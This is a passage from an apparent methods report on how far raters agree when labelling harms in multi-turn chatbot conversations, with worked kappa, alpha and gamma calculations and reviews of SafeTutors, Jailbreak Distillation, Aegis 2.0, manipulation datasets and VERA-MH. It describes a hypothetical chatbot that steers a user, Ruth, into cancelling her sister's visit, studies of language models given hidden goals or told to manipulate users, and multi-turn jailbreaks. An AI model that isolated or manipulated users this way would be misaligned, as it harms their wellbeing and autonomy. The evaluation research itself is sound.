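Suppose Ruth returns to the chatbot a week later because her sister Ellen has offered to visit. In the first three of its ten turns, the chatbot asks about the visit and helps Ruth plan the meals. In turn 4 it recalls that Ellen's last stay left Ruth exhausted. In turn 5 it remarks that some guests take more than they give, and in turn 6 it suggests that Ruth needn't answer Ellen today. In turn 7 it mentions that Ellen forgot Ruth's birthday, and in turn 8 it tells Ruth that it always has time for her. In turn 9 it offers to write a message putting Ellen off. Ruth accepts, and in turn 10 the chatbot gives her the message and a recipe for soup. A kind friend could have said almost any of these things, but over the conversation Ruth went from planning meals for the visit to cancelling it.

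| Unit | What a rater can record here | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|
| Span | The exact words, such as the line about always having time for her | A pattern in which no single phrase is at fault |
| Turn | Which replies are bad, and how many | Harm that builds up, if the rater judges each reply by itself |
| Final turn | A polite message and a soup recipe | Everything that led up to them |
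| Whole conversation | That the chatbot steered Ruth away from her sister | Where this began, and which reply a developer should fix |

Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, warns against choosing units because they are easy to count. Cutting a radio talk show into 30-second intervals, for example, can separate a question from its answer. Turns are more natural units than fixed intervals, but whether "you needn't answer today" is good advice still depends on the surrounding conversation.

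Teams often label a conversation bad if at least one of its turns is labelled bad. Under this rule, the conversation about Ellen passes if each reply passes on its own. The rule also produces more false alarms in longer conversations. If a rater wrongly flags 2% of acceptable turns, and these mistakes are independent, she will wrongly flag 15% of acceptable eight-turn conversations and 55% of acceptable forty-turn ones. Nguyen and colleagues used the same kind of rule to count companion conversations with any overreliance-related behaviour, so longer transcripts had more chances to be counted.

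For harms that build up across turns, it makes more sense to ask raters for a verdict on the whole conversation and then for the turns that support it. This takes more reading time and adds another source of disagreement, since raters who agree on the verdict may point to different turns.

### Do raters agree less on longer conversations?

*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku et al., 2026) reports rater agreement separately for single-turn and multi-turn items. The benchmark tests whether AI tutors in mathematics, physics and chemistry undermine learning, for instance by handing over answers. It has 3,135 single-turn items and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. Three groups of raters checked samples. Undergraduates judged whether the student's questions were scientifically sound and realistic. Doctoral students with teaching experience judged whether each item matched its assigned risk, such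 as encouraging a student to outsource an assignment. Crowdworkers with science degrees then did a simplified version of the doctoral students' task.

The table shows Fleiss' kappa, averaged over the three subjects.

| Raters | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, validity of the questions | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Doctoral students, match to the risk | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
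| Crowdworkers, match to the risk | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.05 |

Agreement was lower on multi-turn items in all nine combinations of rater group and subject. Hazra and colleagues put the average gap at 0.05, although their nine published pairs average 0.043. They attribute the gap to the longer dialogue, where raters can disagree about when the risk emerges and whether the early turns are legitimate teaching support or already part of the problem. In the conversation about Ellen, raters might disagree about whether turn 4 is sympathy or the start of the steering.

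That is plausible, but Hazra and colleagues call it only a likely cause and did not test it. Their figures also suggest that it isn't the full explanation. The undergraduates' gap was about as large as the others, even though they weren't looking for a risk and so had no reason to disagree about when one began. There may be a more general cause, such as the larger number of statements in a long dialogue that a rater could find fault with.

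The design can't isolate the effect of length, because the long items also differ from the short ones in content and subtlety. The team generated the long items separately with a "crescendo" method, in which the student's messages push the tutor step by step towards a chosen bad behaviour.

The mix of labels could also account for the gap. After the team settled disagreements, 93.4% of the undergraduates' items counted as valid, and kappa is very sensitive to small changes when the split is this lopsided. If agreement stays at 98% of items, kappa is 0.84 when 93.4% of the raters' labels are "valid" and 0.79 when 95% are. That drop is as large as the gap in the table. Hazra and colleagues published the mix for each group of raters but not for each format.

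These raters also did not judge whether a tutor's reply was harmful. Two other doctoral students did so for 900 single-turn replies and 300 multi-turn conversations, and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. The published value combines the two formats, although separate values would have been the most useful comparison for safety labels.

A cleaner test would cut copies of the same conversations off after either two or eight turns and assign the versions to raters at random. Until someone runs it, the SafeTutors figures give some reason to expect slightly lower agreement on multi-turn material of this kind. They are of little use for predicting agreement on conversations of forty turns, or on harms that a rater can see only by comparing the beginning with the end.

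### Judging only the last turn

Researchers can avoid disputes about where harm begins by deciding in advance which turn raters will judge. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jailbreak Distillation* for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into breaking its safety rules. In the attacks they studied, harmless-looking dialogue leads up to one reply that either delivers the forbidden content or doesn't. Three experts applied the rubric only to the model's final turn in 100 such conversations, and all three gave the same label in 91.

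Pairs of experts gave the same label 94% of the time. Fleiss' kappa would be 0.88 if the experts used the two labels equally often, and 0.67 if they used one label nine times in ten. An LLM judge matched the experts in all 91 unanimous cases and matched the majority in seven of the other nine.

This is good agreement, but only on whether the last reply fulfilled a request that the team already knew to be harmful. Zhang and colleagues concede that their method may under-penalise attacks that spread harmful content over several replies. For example, a model could give half of a dangerous procedure in turn 3 and the rest in turn 5, then close with safety advice. Labelling only the final turn is sensible for jailbreaks that end in a single decisive reply. But it removes most of the evidence of isolation, dependence or a slow failure to respond to distress, and high agreement on the final turn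 would not make up for that.

### One label for the whole exchange

By contrast, the twelve raters for *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) applied labels "at the dialogue level", with at least three labels per item. The dataset contains 34,248 samples and was built at the chip company NVIDIA to train safety classifiers. Agreement was about 74%, but Ghosh and colleagues don't name the statistic or make clear whether raters had to match on safe versus unsafe or on the full list of two dozen labels, which would be much harder.

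The word "dialogue" is misleading because roughly half the samples are a single prompt and the rest are one prompt with one response. The 74% is therefore not evidence about long conversations. It also can't be compared with the 91% from Jailbreak Distillation to show how labeling whole conversations differs from labeling final turns, because the tasks, labels and statistics all differ.

Aegis 2.0 shows what is lost when a prompt and its response share one label. Ghosh and colleagues chose one label per exchange to keep the work manageable. They then needed separate labels for prompts and responses, because a classifier has to tell a dangerous request from a dangerous answer. Both parts of an exchange marked safe could inherit that label, but the response in an exchange marked unsafe might have been a proper refusal. The team had three language models label the responses in unsafe exchanges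 and took the majority verdict. Classifiers trained on the models' labels were substantially better at judging responses than classifiers trained on the inherited ones.

So even with two messages, the team could not recover from the human label which side was at fault. A label on a forty-turn conversation leaves far more open. (VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, also uses whole conversations, and the section on distress covers it.)

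### Scoring where a problem starts and ends

Suppose two raters both conclude that the chatbot isolated Ruth from her sister. One marks turns 4–6, where the chatbot turned her against the visit, and the other marks turns 6–9, where it helped her act on her doubts.

The two raters agree on the conversation as a whole and on five of its ten turns. Neither marked turns 1, 2, 3 or 10, and both marked turn 6. Since raters can choose where their spans start and end, a correction for chance agreement has to account for the lengths of those spans as well as how many turns each rater marked. Krippendorff calls this kind of marking "unitizing" and provides several versions of alpha for it, two of which apply here.

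The simpler version treats every stretch of the conversation as either marked or unmarked. It uses the ordinary alpha formula, with an expected disagreement of

$$D_e = \frac{2\,\ell_m\,\ell_g}{\ell^2 - \sum_i L_i^2 - \ell_g}$$

Here $\ell$ is the combined length the raters read (20 turns), $\ell_m$ is the length they marked (3 + 4 = 7), $\ell_g$ is the length they left unmarked (13), and $L_i$ is the length of each marked span. The subtractions prevent a span from counting as a chance match with itself. Expected disagreement is 182 / 362, or about 0.503. The raters disagreed on half the turns, so alpha is 1 − 0.5 / 0.503, or about 0.01.

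The other version ignores the text that nobody marked and looks only at how well the spans coincide. The two spans have five turns that they don't share (4, 5, 7, 8 and 9), so the observed mismatch is 5. To find the mismatch expected by chance, imagine sliding one span past the other. For spans of lengths $a$ and $b$, the average mismatch is

$$\frac{a^2 + b^2}{a + b} = \frac{9 + 16}{7} \approx 3.57$$

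Alpha is then 1 − 5 / 3.57 = −0.40. The two spans overlap less than spans of these lengths would if they met at a random point.

| What someone compares | Result |
|---|---|
| Verdict on the whole conversation | Both raters see harm |
| Labels on each turn | 5 of 10 match |
| Alpha, marked versus unmarked | 0.01 |
| Alpha, fit between the marked spans | −0.40 |

One conversation is too few to show how reliable two raters are, so in practice a team would pool many. If the team adds nine ten-turn conversations in which neither rater marks anything, alpha for marked versus unmarked turns rises from 0.01 to 0.26, because the raters have now agreed on a lot of harmless text, but alpha for the fit between spans stays at −0.40. A team that wants to know whether raters can locate a problem should report the span alpha, and a team that also wants to credit raters for correctly leaving text unmarked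 should report both.

A third version of alpha compares only the categories that raters assign where their spans overlap. In Krippendorff's worked example, two raters mark nine spans and score each from 1 to 5. This alpha is 0.74, while the alpha for marked versus unmarked text is 0.34. The 0.74 is based on only 39% of the text. Similarly, Ruth's two raters could agree perfectly that turn 6 shows "isolation", but this alpha would leave out the five turns they dispute.

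Papers that report an "alpha for unitizing" should name the version and its date. Krippendorff published a simplified coefficient in the first printing of his textbook's third edition, then withdrew it after a group in Caen, France, found that it did not reflect some disagreements.

Members of that group had their own approach. Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier (2015), in *The Unified and Holistic Method Gamma (γ) for Inter-Annotator Agreement Measure*, start by working out which of one rater's spans corresponds to which of the other's. Their usual cost for pairing two spans, ignoring categories, is

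$$d = \left(\frac{|\text{start}_1 - \text{start}_2| + |\text{end}_1 - \text{end}_2|}{L_1 + L_2}\right)^2$$

On this scale, each unpaired span carries a penalty of 1. The spans from Ruth's raters start two turns apart and end three turns apart, so pairing them carries a penalty of (5/7)², or about 0.51. Leaving both unpaired would carry a penalty of 2, so the method treats them as two readings of the same episode. When raters mark many spans, gamma uses the set of pairings with the lowest total penalty, including an added penalty for pairs with different categories. It then calculates the penalty for randomly generated annotations in the same way. Gamma is 1 minus the observed penalty divided by this random penalty.

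Gamma gives credit for near misses that alpha counts as complete failures. If one rater marks turns 4–5 and the other marks 6–7, the spans don't overlap, so alpha treats each as unmatched. Gamma pairs them with a penalty of 1. This seems closer to what a safety team would conclude, that both raters noticed the same deterioration and placed it slightly differently. However, gamma's value depends on how the software generates its random annotations and on how much weight the team gives to position and category. *Inter Coder Agreement Measures*, by Mathet, Widlöcher and colleagues, provides programs for both gamma and the unitizing alphas.

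Neither coefficient is easy to explain to a developer, so it helps to report the distance between the raters' starting points as well, which is two turns here. A list of these distances would also have tested Hazra and colleagues' explanation for their gap. If raters disagree mainly about when a risk begins, their end points should match much better than their starting points.

### Hindsight, context and fatigue

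Two raters may mark different starting points just because one reads ahead before labelling and the other doesn't. Turn 4, in which the chatbot recalls that Ellen's last visit was tiring, looks innocent to a rater who labels each turn as she reaches it, but worse to one who has already read turn 9. The rubric should tell raters whether to read to the end before labelling, and whether they may go back and change earlier labels. Labelling each turn as it comes is closer to what the user experienced, while reading to the end first suits a team that wants to find the first sign of trouble.

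Raters also need to see the same amount of earlier text. To test how much this matters, a team can randomly assign half its raters to see the full history and half to see only the last four turns. It should compare how often each group flags a reply, as well as how much the raters within each group agree. Raters who see little context may agree more and still be wrong, like the readers of the ghost story in the first section.

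Fatigue is a more obvious worry with long transcripts. The SafeTutors undergraduates took about 2.5 minutes over a single-turn item and about 6 minutes over a conversation of five to eight turns. At that pace, the 150 short and 100 long items assigned to each rater would take about 16 hours. They also spent much less time per turn on the long items, roughly 45 to 72 seconds. The later turns may just have been easy once they understood the problem, but skimming would produce the same pattern. The published agreement figures are broken down by rater group, subject and format, but not by how long a rater had been working, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

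Giving each rater the conversations in a different random order would help show whether fatigue affects the labels. If agreement then falls for conversations that raters reached late in a session, fatigue is a likely cause. When everyone reads in the same order, agreement may fall only because the later conversations are harder.

### Why 1,000 turns are not 1,000 observations

If two raters label every chatbot turn in 100 conversations with ten chatbot turns each, they produce 1,000 pairs of labels to compare. But the turns within a conversation share a user, a topic and a history. A rater who decides at turn 4 that the chatbot is working against the user will probably interpret the next five turns with that in mind. A second rater who saw nothing wrong at turn 4 may disagree with the first on all five because of that single difference in judgement.

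Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of turns, $m$ is the number of turns per conversation, and $\rho$ is the within-conversation correlation in whether the two raters matched. Suppose the raters match on 900 of the 1,000 turns. If the 100 mismatches are scattered at random, $\rho$ is 0 and the 95% confidence interval around 90% is about ±1.9 percentage points. If they all come from ten conversations in which the raters disagreed on every turn, $\rho$ is 1, the effective sample is only 100 turns, and the interval is ±5.9 points. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the effective sample is 270 turns and the interval is ±3.6 points.

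For kappa, alpha or gamma there is no equally simple formula, but a team can get an interval by resampling whole conversations:

1. Draw 100 conversations at random from the 100 in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep every turn of each drawn conversation, with every rater's labels.
3. Calculate the coefficient on this new dataset.
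4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual turns instead of whole conversations would break up the runs of related disagreements and make the interval too narrow. Standard software may not account for which rows in a file belong to the same conversation. Krippendorff offers an algorithm for bootstrapping alpha, as this kind of resampling is called, in *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability*. Anyone who applies such a tool to turn labels should check whether it resamples turns or conversations.

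If one user contributed twenty of the transcripts, or one test scenario generated them, those transcripts will resemble each other, and the team should resample users or scenarios instead of conversations. With only a dozen or two groups to draw from, the interval tends to be too narrow even when the team resamples correctly. If only three conversations contain any flagged turns, some resampled datasets will contain none, and the coefficient will be undefined for them. This is a sign that the sample is too small to measure agreement on that label.

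Resampling conversations also keeps the same raters throughout, so the interval doesn't measure how much the coefficient might change with other raters, only with other conversations. With two or three raters, resampling the raters as well would give a very unstable estimate, so the only real remedy is to recruit more raters.

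## How far do raters agree on manipulation?

In the published studies, raters agree moderately on whether one person is manipulating another, and less on how the manipulation is done. When they pick the most manipulative of several chatbot replies, they agree about as often as they would by chance. The five studies discussed here define manipulation differently, and most of their definitions depend on facts that a transcript doesn't contain.

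### What the definitions require

Three of the studies concern people manipulating other people. *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) labels film dialogues and defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the manipulator's benefit. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses transcripts of the reality show *Survivor* and describes manipulation as a deceptive tactic for personal gain. *CLAIM* (Sheshanarayana, Magar and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of eleven techniques for courtroom transcripts, one of which is "persuasion". That technique includes influencing people through reasoning, so a lawyer could be labelled manipulative for arguing well.

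The other two studies concern AI systems. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as strategic and covert influence that interferes with or bypasses a person's rational deliberation to serve the manipulator's goals. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) includes any action designed to influence beliefs, desires or emotions for reasons beyond truth-telling, so even an accurate reply can count as manipulative.

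These definitions depend on the manipulator's intent, on hidden means, or on what happens to the target. In Ruth's first conversation, about the dinner, a rater has only partial evidence of hidden means and harm, for the reasons given in the first section, and no direct evidence of intent. The chatbot may be trying to keep her online, or it may be trying clumsily to comfort her.

Intent is especially hard to judge in chatbots because raters may not even agree that a chatbot has goals of its own. A film character, by contrast, has motives that the scriptwriter supplied and the audience can often infer.

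| Study | Who might be manipulating | Raters and items | Question | Agreement between humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Film characters | 17 students, three per dialogue, 4,000 dialogues | Is manipulation present? | Fleiss' kappa 0.596 |
| Khanna and colleagues | *Survivor* contestants | Five students, 220 dialogues | Which techniques, if any? | Fleiss' kappa 0.429 |
| Sheshanarayana and colleagues | People in real and televised courtrooms | The four authors, 100 dialogues | Is it present? Who is the main manipulator? Which techniques? | Cohen's kappa 0.68 and 0.59; alpha 0.41 |
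| Yue and colleagues | Language models | 14 raters, two per dialogue, 1,680 dialogues | How strong is each of 15 strategies? | Not reported |
| Eshuijs and colleagues | A language model | Three crowdworkers per question, 130 questions | Which of three replies is most manipulative, and which least? | Alpha near 0 for single choices, 0.20 for rankings |

### Is manipulation present?

Manipulation is rare in most dialogue, so Wang and colleagues searched a large collection of film scripts for likely cases. They used 175 phrases typical of manipulative talk, such as "you are too sensitive", and a classifier trained on examples they had checked by hand. They then asked students whether each of the 4,876 dialogues they found contained "elements of mental manipulation".

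The kappa of 0.596 follows from the published counts. All three raters agreed on 2,915 of the 4,000 dialogues in the final dataset and split two to one on the other 1,085, so pairs of raters gave the same answer 82% of the time. Raters answered "yes" 66% of the time, so they would agree 55% of the time by chance, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.596.

This calculation uses only the 4,000 dialogues left after a quality review removed 876. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose which to remove. Some probably lacked a full set of ratings, since three for each of the original 4,876 dialogues would have made 14,628 and the team collected "more than 13K". But if the raters had split two to one on all 876, half of them in each direction, kappa for the full set would have been only 0.42.

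The student raters' feedback suggests some reasons for the disagreement. Some had a higher threshold for manipulation than others. Some recognised the film and knew more than the dialogue contained. In some dialogues, both characters seemed to be manipulating each other. Raters also reported that long sessions made them oversensitive to manipulation. The more confident raters agreed with their colleagues no more often than the others did.

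The courtroom study's kappa of 0.68 for presence is higher, but it is weaker evidence that people outside the study could apply the rubric. The raters were the four authors, who measured agreement on 100 dialogues after labelling the whole dataset, partly with the help of language models' output. They don't explain how they calculated Cohen's kappa, which is defined for two raters, from four raters' labels.

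### Which technique is it?

Raters can agree that a conversation is manipulative but have different reasons. One rater might call Ruth's conversation manipulative because the chatbot isolated her, and another because it flattered her. They would agree on a yes/no question but disagree if asked which techniques the chatbot used.

In the courtroom study, agreement among the same four people was 0.68 on whether manipulation was present but only 0.41 on which techniques were used. The two values aren't strictly comparable. The second is an alpha for sets of labels, and Sheshanarayana and colleagues don't name the distance they used. They also asked about techniques only where a rater had already marked manipulation, so the 0.41 leaves out agreement on dialogues that every rater judged free of it.

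The film data show the same pattern. All three students marked 2,016 dialogues as manipulative, but in 268 of these (13%) no two students chose the same technique, even though each could choose up to three. Some may have used the "cannot decide" option, which would also be a sign that they saw manipulation but could not name the technique.

The 0.429 from Khanna and colleagues is easy to mistake for a yes/no figure like the 0.596 for films. It actually covers twelve labels, namely eleven techniques and "non-manipulative". The raters could give a dialogue several labels, and the most frequent label became the final one, even without an absolute majority. The study also reports how many of the five raters supported each final label on average:

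| Final label | Average number of supporters, out of five |
|---|---|
| Non-manipulative | 3.02 |
| Brandishing anger | 2.77 |
| Persuasion or seduction | 2.60 |
| Intimidation | 2.30 |
| Denial | 1.90 |
| Accusation | 1.80 |
| Feigning innocence | 1.78 |

Anyone who treats these labels as correct for a technique is usually relying on two or three of the five raters. The averages also look too low for a kappa of 0.429, because kappa can't be higher than raw agreement, and only 40% of rater pairs match when five raters split three to two. Fleiss' kappa normally expects one label from each rater, and Khanna and colleagues don't explain how they adapted it to several labels per rater.

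Techniques that depend on an inner state did worst. "Feigning innocence" requires a rater to decide that a speaker who claims to have caused harm by accident is lying, whereas anger is usually visible in the words. Labels that name conduct, such as the "Isolation" category in *INTIMA*, avoid some of this difficulty. (Whether a rater would choose the same technique again is a separate question, which the section on retesting covers.)

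The courtroom raters also had to name the main manipulator, and their agreement on this was 0.59. Raters of chatbot transcripts usually do not have to do this because they assess only the chatbot's conduct.

### What a correlation with an AI judge leaves out

Yue and colleagues tested 13 language models in four-turn conversations. Each model played an assistant with an objective hidden from the user, while another model played a user with particular weaknesses. An LLM judge scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency and emotional blackmail, for a maximum total of 150. Fourteen people, in seven pairs, scored 1,680 of the conversations in the same way.

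The humans and the judge could also read the private reasoning the assistant wrote before each reply, which makes intent far easier to judge. If Ruth's chatbot had written "keep her at home so that she goes on talking to me", the rater who found its conduct acceptable might well have changed his mind. Raters of ordinary chat logs seldom have such evidence, so a developer can't infer from this study how well they would agree.

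The human totals varied widely. Some raters used a range from 0 to 120, while the judge's totals mostly lay between 20 and 40. Even two people who had scored the same 240 conversations used the scale differently. Yue and colleagues therefore standardised each person's scores by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation. An invented example shows what this does:

| | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 | Conversation 3 |
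|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, raw total | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Rater B, raw total | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Either rater, standardised | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |

Standardising the scores makes the raters appear to agree perfectly, because it removes differences in how severely they rate and how much of the scale they use. A score of 0 then means "average for this rater", which could be harmless or alarming. Standardised scores are acceptable for ranking conversations, but a safety label usually has to establish whether a conversation is manipulative at all.

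The standardised human scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, which means that the judge's scores account for about 21% of the variation in the human scores. Yue and colleagues call the correlation strong evidence of consistency and cite a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸. The p-value shows only that the correlation isn't zero, and with 1,680 conversations even a correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant. The team had also used the judge's results to choose scenarios covering a range of intensities, which tends to make a correlation higher than in a random sample.

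Nor does the 0.459 measure how well the humans agreed with each other. Suppose the team averaged the two raters' standardised scores for each conversation, as the p-value suggests. If each rater's scores have a correlation of $c$ with the judge's, and the two raters' scores have a correlation of $h$ with each other, the judge's correlation with their average is

$$r = c\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+h}}$$

An $r$ of 0.459 could come from two raters whose scores are unrelated ($h$ = 0, $c$ = 0.32) or from two who nearly always rank conversations alike ($h$ = 0.8, $c$ = 0.44). Two people scored every conversation, so an absolute-agreement ICC on the raw totals would have measured their agreement directly.

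### Choosing the most manipulative reply

Eshuijs and colleagues wanted to know whether an LLM judge detects manipulation better when it can compare a reply with a more honest alternative. They needed replies that differed in manipulativeness, so they asked crowdworkers to check that theirs did. For each of 130 user questions, the crowdworkers read three replies from the same small model. One was its ordinary reply. For another, the researchers told the model to manipulate, for instance by implying expertise or inventing a deadline. For the third, they gave the same instruction but altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest.

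For each question, three people chose the most and the least manipulative of three replies. Alpha was between −0.03 and 0.04 for these choices and for the pairwise comparisons that follow from them, and 0.20 for the full ranking of the replies.

Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that subtle manipulation is ambiguous, which is probably true. They also argue that alpha is low "despite high raw agreement" because most raters found the provoked reply more manipulative than the ordinary one, so raters would often agree by chance. This is the kappa paradox from the section on statistics, and the study's appendix contains the figures needed to test this explanation.

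Raters judged the provoked reply more manipulative in 72% of ratings. Two people choosing it at random at that rate would agree 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 60% of the time, and the actual raters agreed 59% of the time. They therefore did no better than chance, although they could have exceeded it by 40 percentage points. The lopsided split isn't obscuring high agreement, because raw agreement wasn't high and even AC1, which is less sensitive to such splits, would be only about 0.31.

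The researchers worked out each ranking from the same two choices and never asked raters a separate ranking question. The ranking's apparent improvement, from about 0 to 0.20, must therefore come from the calculation, so it doesn't show that teams should ask raters to rank replies.

The likely explanation is that the two measures use different units. For the pairwise comparison, the item is a question, and alpha measures whether raters agree on *which* questions have an unusually manipulative provoked reply. For the ranking, the item is presumably a single reply, so a shared tendency to rank provoked replies above the others raises alpha. If every rater had that 72% tendency but otherwise ranked at random, and the honesty-adjusted replies were ranked like the ordinary ones, alpha for the rankings would be about 0.15. That is within the published confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.27, so the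 tendency could account for most of the 0.20.

Majority votes make the tendency look even stronger. In the nine of 13 categories that the team kept for its main experiment, the majority found the provoked reply more manipulative than the ordinary one for 92% of questions, compared with 77% for individual ratings. Three independent raters would produce such a majority 87% of the time if each had the same 77% chance of finding the provoked reply more manipulative on every question.

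The ratings contain some information about individual questions, since the human majority matched an LLM judge on 84% of the questions without a tie, compared with 77% expected by chance. They are good evidence that instructing the model to manipulate made its replies more manipulative on average, which is mainly what the study needed to show, but very poor evidence about any particular reply.

### Better questions or easier cases?

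Raters appear to agree more when asked a yes/no question than when given a list of techniques, but a yes answer doesn't show their reasons. None of the five studies tested this by asking similar raters differently worded questions about the same conversations. A team could run this test by asking half its raters whether a chatbot is manipulative and the other half whether it discourages the user from seeing other people.

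Teams can also raise agreement by removing the conversations that raters disputed. Wang and colleagues released two versions of their dataset, one with majority labels for all 4,000 dialogues and one with only the 2,915 on which all three raters agreed. Kappa is 0.596 for the first and would be 1 for the second, although the raters, the rubric and the answers are the same. Some of the unanimity is also due to chance, since three people who said "yes" to 66% of dialogues at random would all agree on 33% of them.

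Removing disputed dialogues also raises models' measured accuracy. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a few examples to learn from, its accuracy was 72.4% on the unanimous version and 67.2% on the majority version. If it did equally well on unanimous dialogues in both tests, its accuracy on the disputed ones was about 53%. This isn't solely a failing of the model, because when raters split two to one, one of the three humans also disagrees with the majority label.

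Sheshanarayana and colleagues tried to include only courtroom dialogues with a majority consensus. If they drew their 100 test dialogues from these, the 0.68 was measured after some of the hardest cases had been removed.

Eshuijs and colleagues had a better reason for dropping four categories of manipulation. An LLM judge gave inconsistent results on them, and inspection showed that some ordinary replies were already manipulative in the same way, or that the provoked manipulation was too subtle to detect. In the "false dichotomy" category, for example, the ordinary reply also tended to present two options as the only ones. Dropping these categories raised alpha for the rankings only from 0.20 to 0.23, and alpha for the single choices stayed near zero.

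A unanimous subset can help teach raters what clear manipulation looks like. But a classifier that screens live conversations also has to handle the ones people find difficult, so a team should report agreement on the full set, how many items it then removed, and which way raters leaned on those items. In the film data, most raters labelled 802 of the 1,085 disputed dialogues "manipulative", so the unanimous version leaves out many of the borderline cases that a safety team would most want to study.

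## How far do clinicians agree on distress and on responses to it?

Two 2026 studies found very different levels of agreement among clinicians on chatbots' responses to distress. In one, clinicians who used a checklist to rate how chatbots handled suicidal users reached an alpha of 0.77. In the other, three psychiatrists who scored chatbots' mental health replies on five-point scales had single-rater ICCs between 0.087 and 0.295. Neither study reports how often clinicians agreed about the user's distress itself.

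### A checklist for suicidal conversations

Spring Health, a mental health company, built the benchmark VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health). A language model plays a user whose profile sets a level of suicide risk and how openly the user discloses it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the human validation study, combined ten profiles, three language models as users and three chatbots to produce 90 conversations of at most 20 turns or 4,000 words.

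Six clinicians employed by Spring Health, with 8 to 21 years of experience, rated the conversations. One psychologist and two counsellors or therapists read each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot they were rating. Their answers to a 30-item form determined a rating on each of five dimensions: whether the chatbot detected potential risk, confirmed it, guided the user to human care, held a supportive conversation and kept to the limits of an AI. The possible ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The most serious failing on a dimension decided its rating.

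Suppose Ruth tells her chatbot that she hasn't slept for days and that nobody would notice if she were gone. The chatbot replies that this sounds painfully lonely, suggests that she see her doctor, and asks how she spends her evenings. If it never asks whether she is safe or thinking about suicide, its rating on the form for confirming risk is "high potential for harm", however warm the rest of the conversation is. A clinician can check the transcript for that question.

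The alpha of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.82. All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (90 conversations with five dimensions each), two of the three agreed in 113, and all three differed in one. Bentley and colleagues write that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, which is the share of cases without a unanimous rating. Alpha is based on pairs of clinicians, who disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons (17%), compared with about 72% expected by chance.

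The 0.77 pools five dimensions that received very different ratings:

| Dimension | "High potential for harm", out of 270 ratings |
|---|---|
| Detects potential risk | 4 |
| Confirms risk | 145 |
| Guides to human care | 134 |
| Supportive conversation | 2 |
| Follows AI boundaries | 37 |

Pooling the dimensions raises agreement, because every clinician will find more serious failings in the second and third rows of the table than in the fourth. Two people who knew only the frequencies in this table and otherwise rated at random would have a pooled alpha of about 0.30 on whether a rating is "high potential for harm" or anything else, without knowing which conversations were worse. The clinicians' 0.77 is clearly higher, but it overstates how well they distinguished conversations on a given dimension. Alphas for the separate dimensions varied and had wider intervals.

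The interval of 0.71 to 0.82 is probably too narrow as well, because Bentley and colleagues resampled whole conversations as if they were independent, although each profile generated nine of them. Their published interval is still wider than the 0.73 to 0.80 in an earlier preprint, *VERA-MH* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026).

When clinicians disagreed, their ratings were often far apart. In 63 of the 229 disagreements (27.5%), one clinician chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Random ratings with the same overall frequencies would produce this split in about 20% of disagreements. Only 51 disagreements (22.3%) were between "best practice" and "suboptimal", compared with about 29% expected by chance.

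Because the most serious failing decides the rating, a disagreement about one item can produce very different ratings. One item covers whether the chatbot encouraged the user to seek both professional help and support from someone she trusts. Suppose the chatbot tells Ruth to see her doctor and adds that "your sister sounds kind". One clinician counts the remark as encouragement to contact her sister, and another doesn't. If they find nothing else wrong, their ratings for guiding Ruth to human care are at opposite ends of the scale. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring rule may undermine the validity of the ratings. A team that wants to know how serious a disagreement is should therefore look at the item answers as well as the final ratings.

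### How closely an LLM judge follows the clinicians

Four language models, acting as judges, filled in the same form as the clinicians. GPT-4o, the main judge, had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' consensus, slightly higher than the clinicians had with each other. A majority verdict removes some of the noise in individual ratings and is easier to match, so the higher alpha doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better rater than a clinician. GPT-4o disagreed with individual clinicians in 232 of 1,350 cases, almost exactly as often as the clinicians disagreed with each other.

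The clinicians' consensus was "high potential for harm" in 106 cases. The judges identified 82 to 90 of these, a sensitivity of 77% to 85%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha with the consensus (0.82) but the lowest sensitivity, while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and the highest sensitivity. These differences are small and uncertain, but they show why a developer shouldn't choose a judge by its alpha alone. Alpha gives a missed high-harm case the same weight as a disagreement over whether a safe reply was too repetitive.

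As a judge, GPT-4o understated a clinician's "high potential for harm" in 61 comparisons and overstated the harm in 53. These full counts don't support Bentley and colleagues' suggestion that the judge errs on the side of caution when it disagrees with clinicians. They based that suggestion on the most common mismatch, in which the judge chose "high potential for harm" and the clinician chose "best practice".

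Its agreement with the consensus also depended on the chatbot, with an alpha of 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for conversations with Gemini 3. Each value rests on only 30 conversations. During practice, the clinicians had also been less consistent on chatbots that gave longer responses covering more ground, so a judge validated on one chatbot may do worse on the next. (A later section covers what happened when the judges rated the same conversations again.)

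### Three psychiatrists and eight scales

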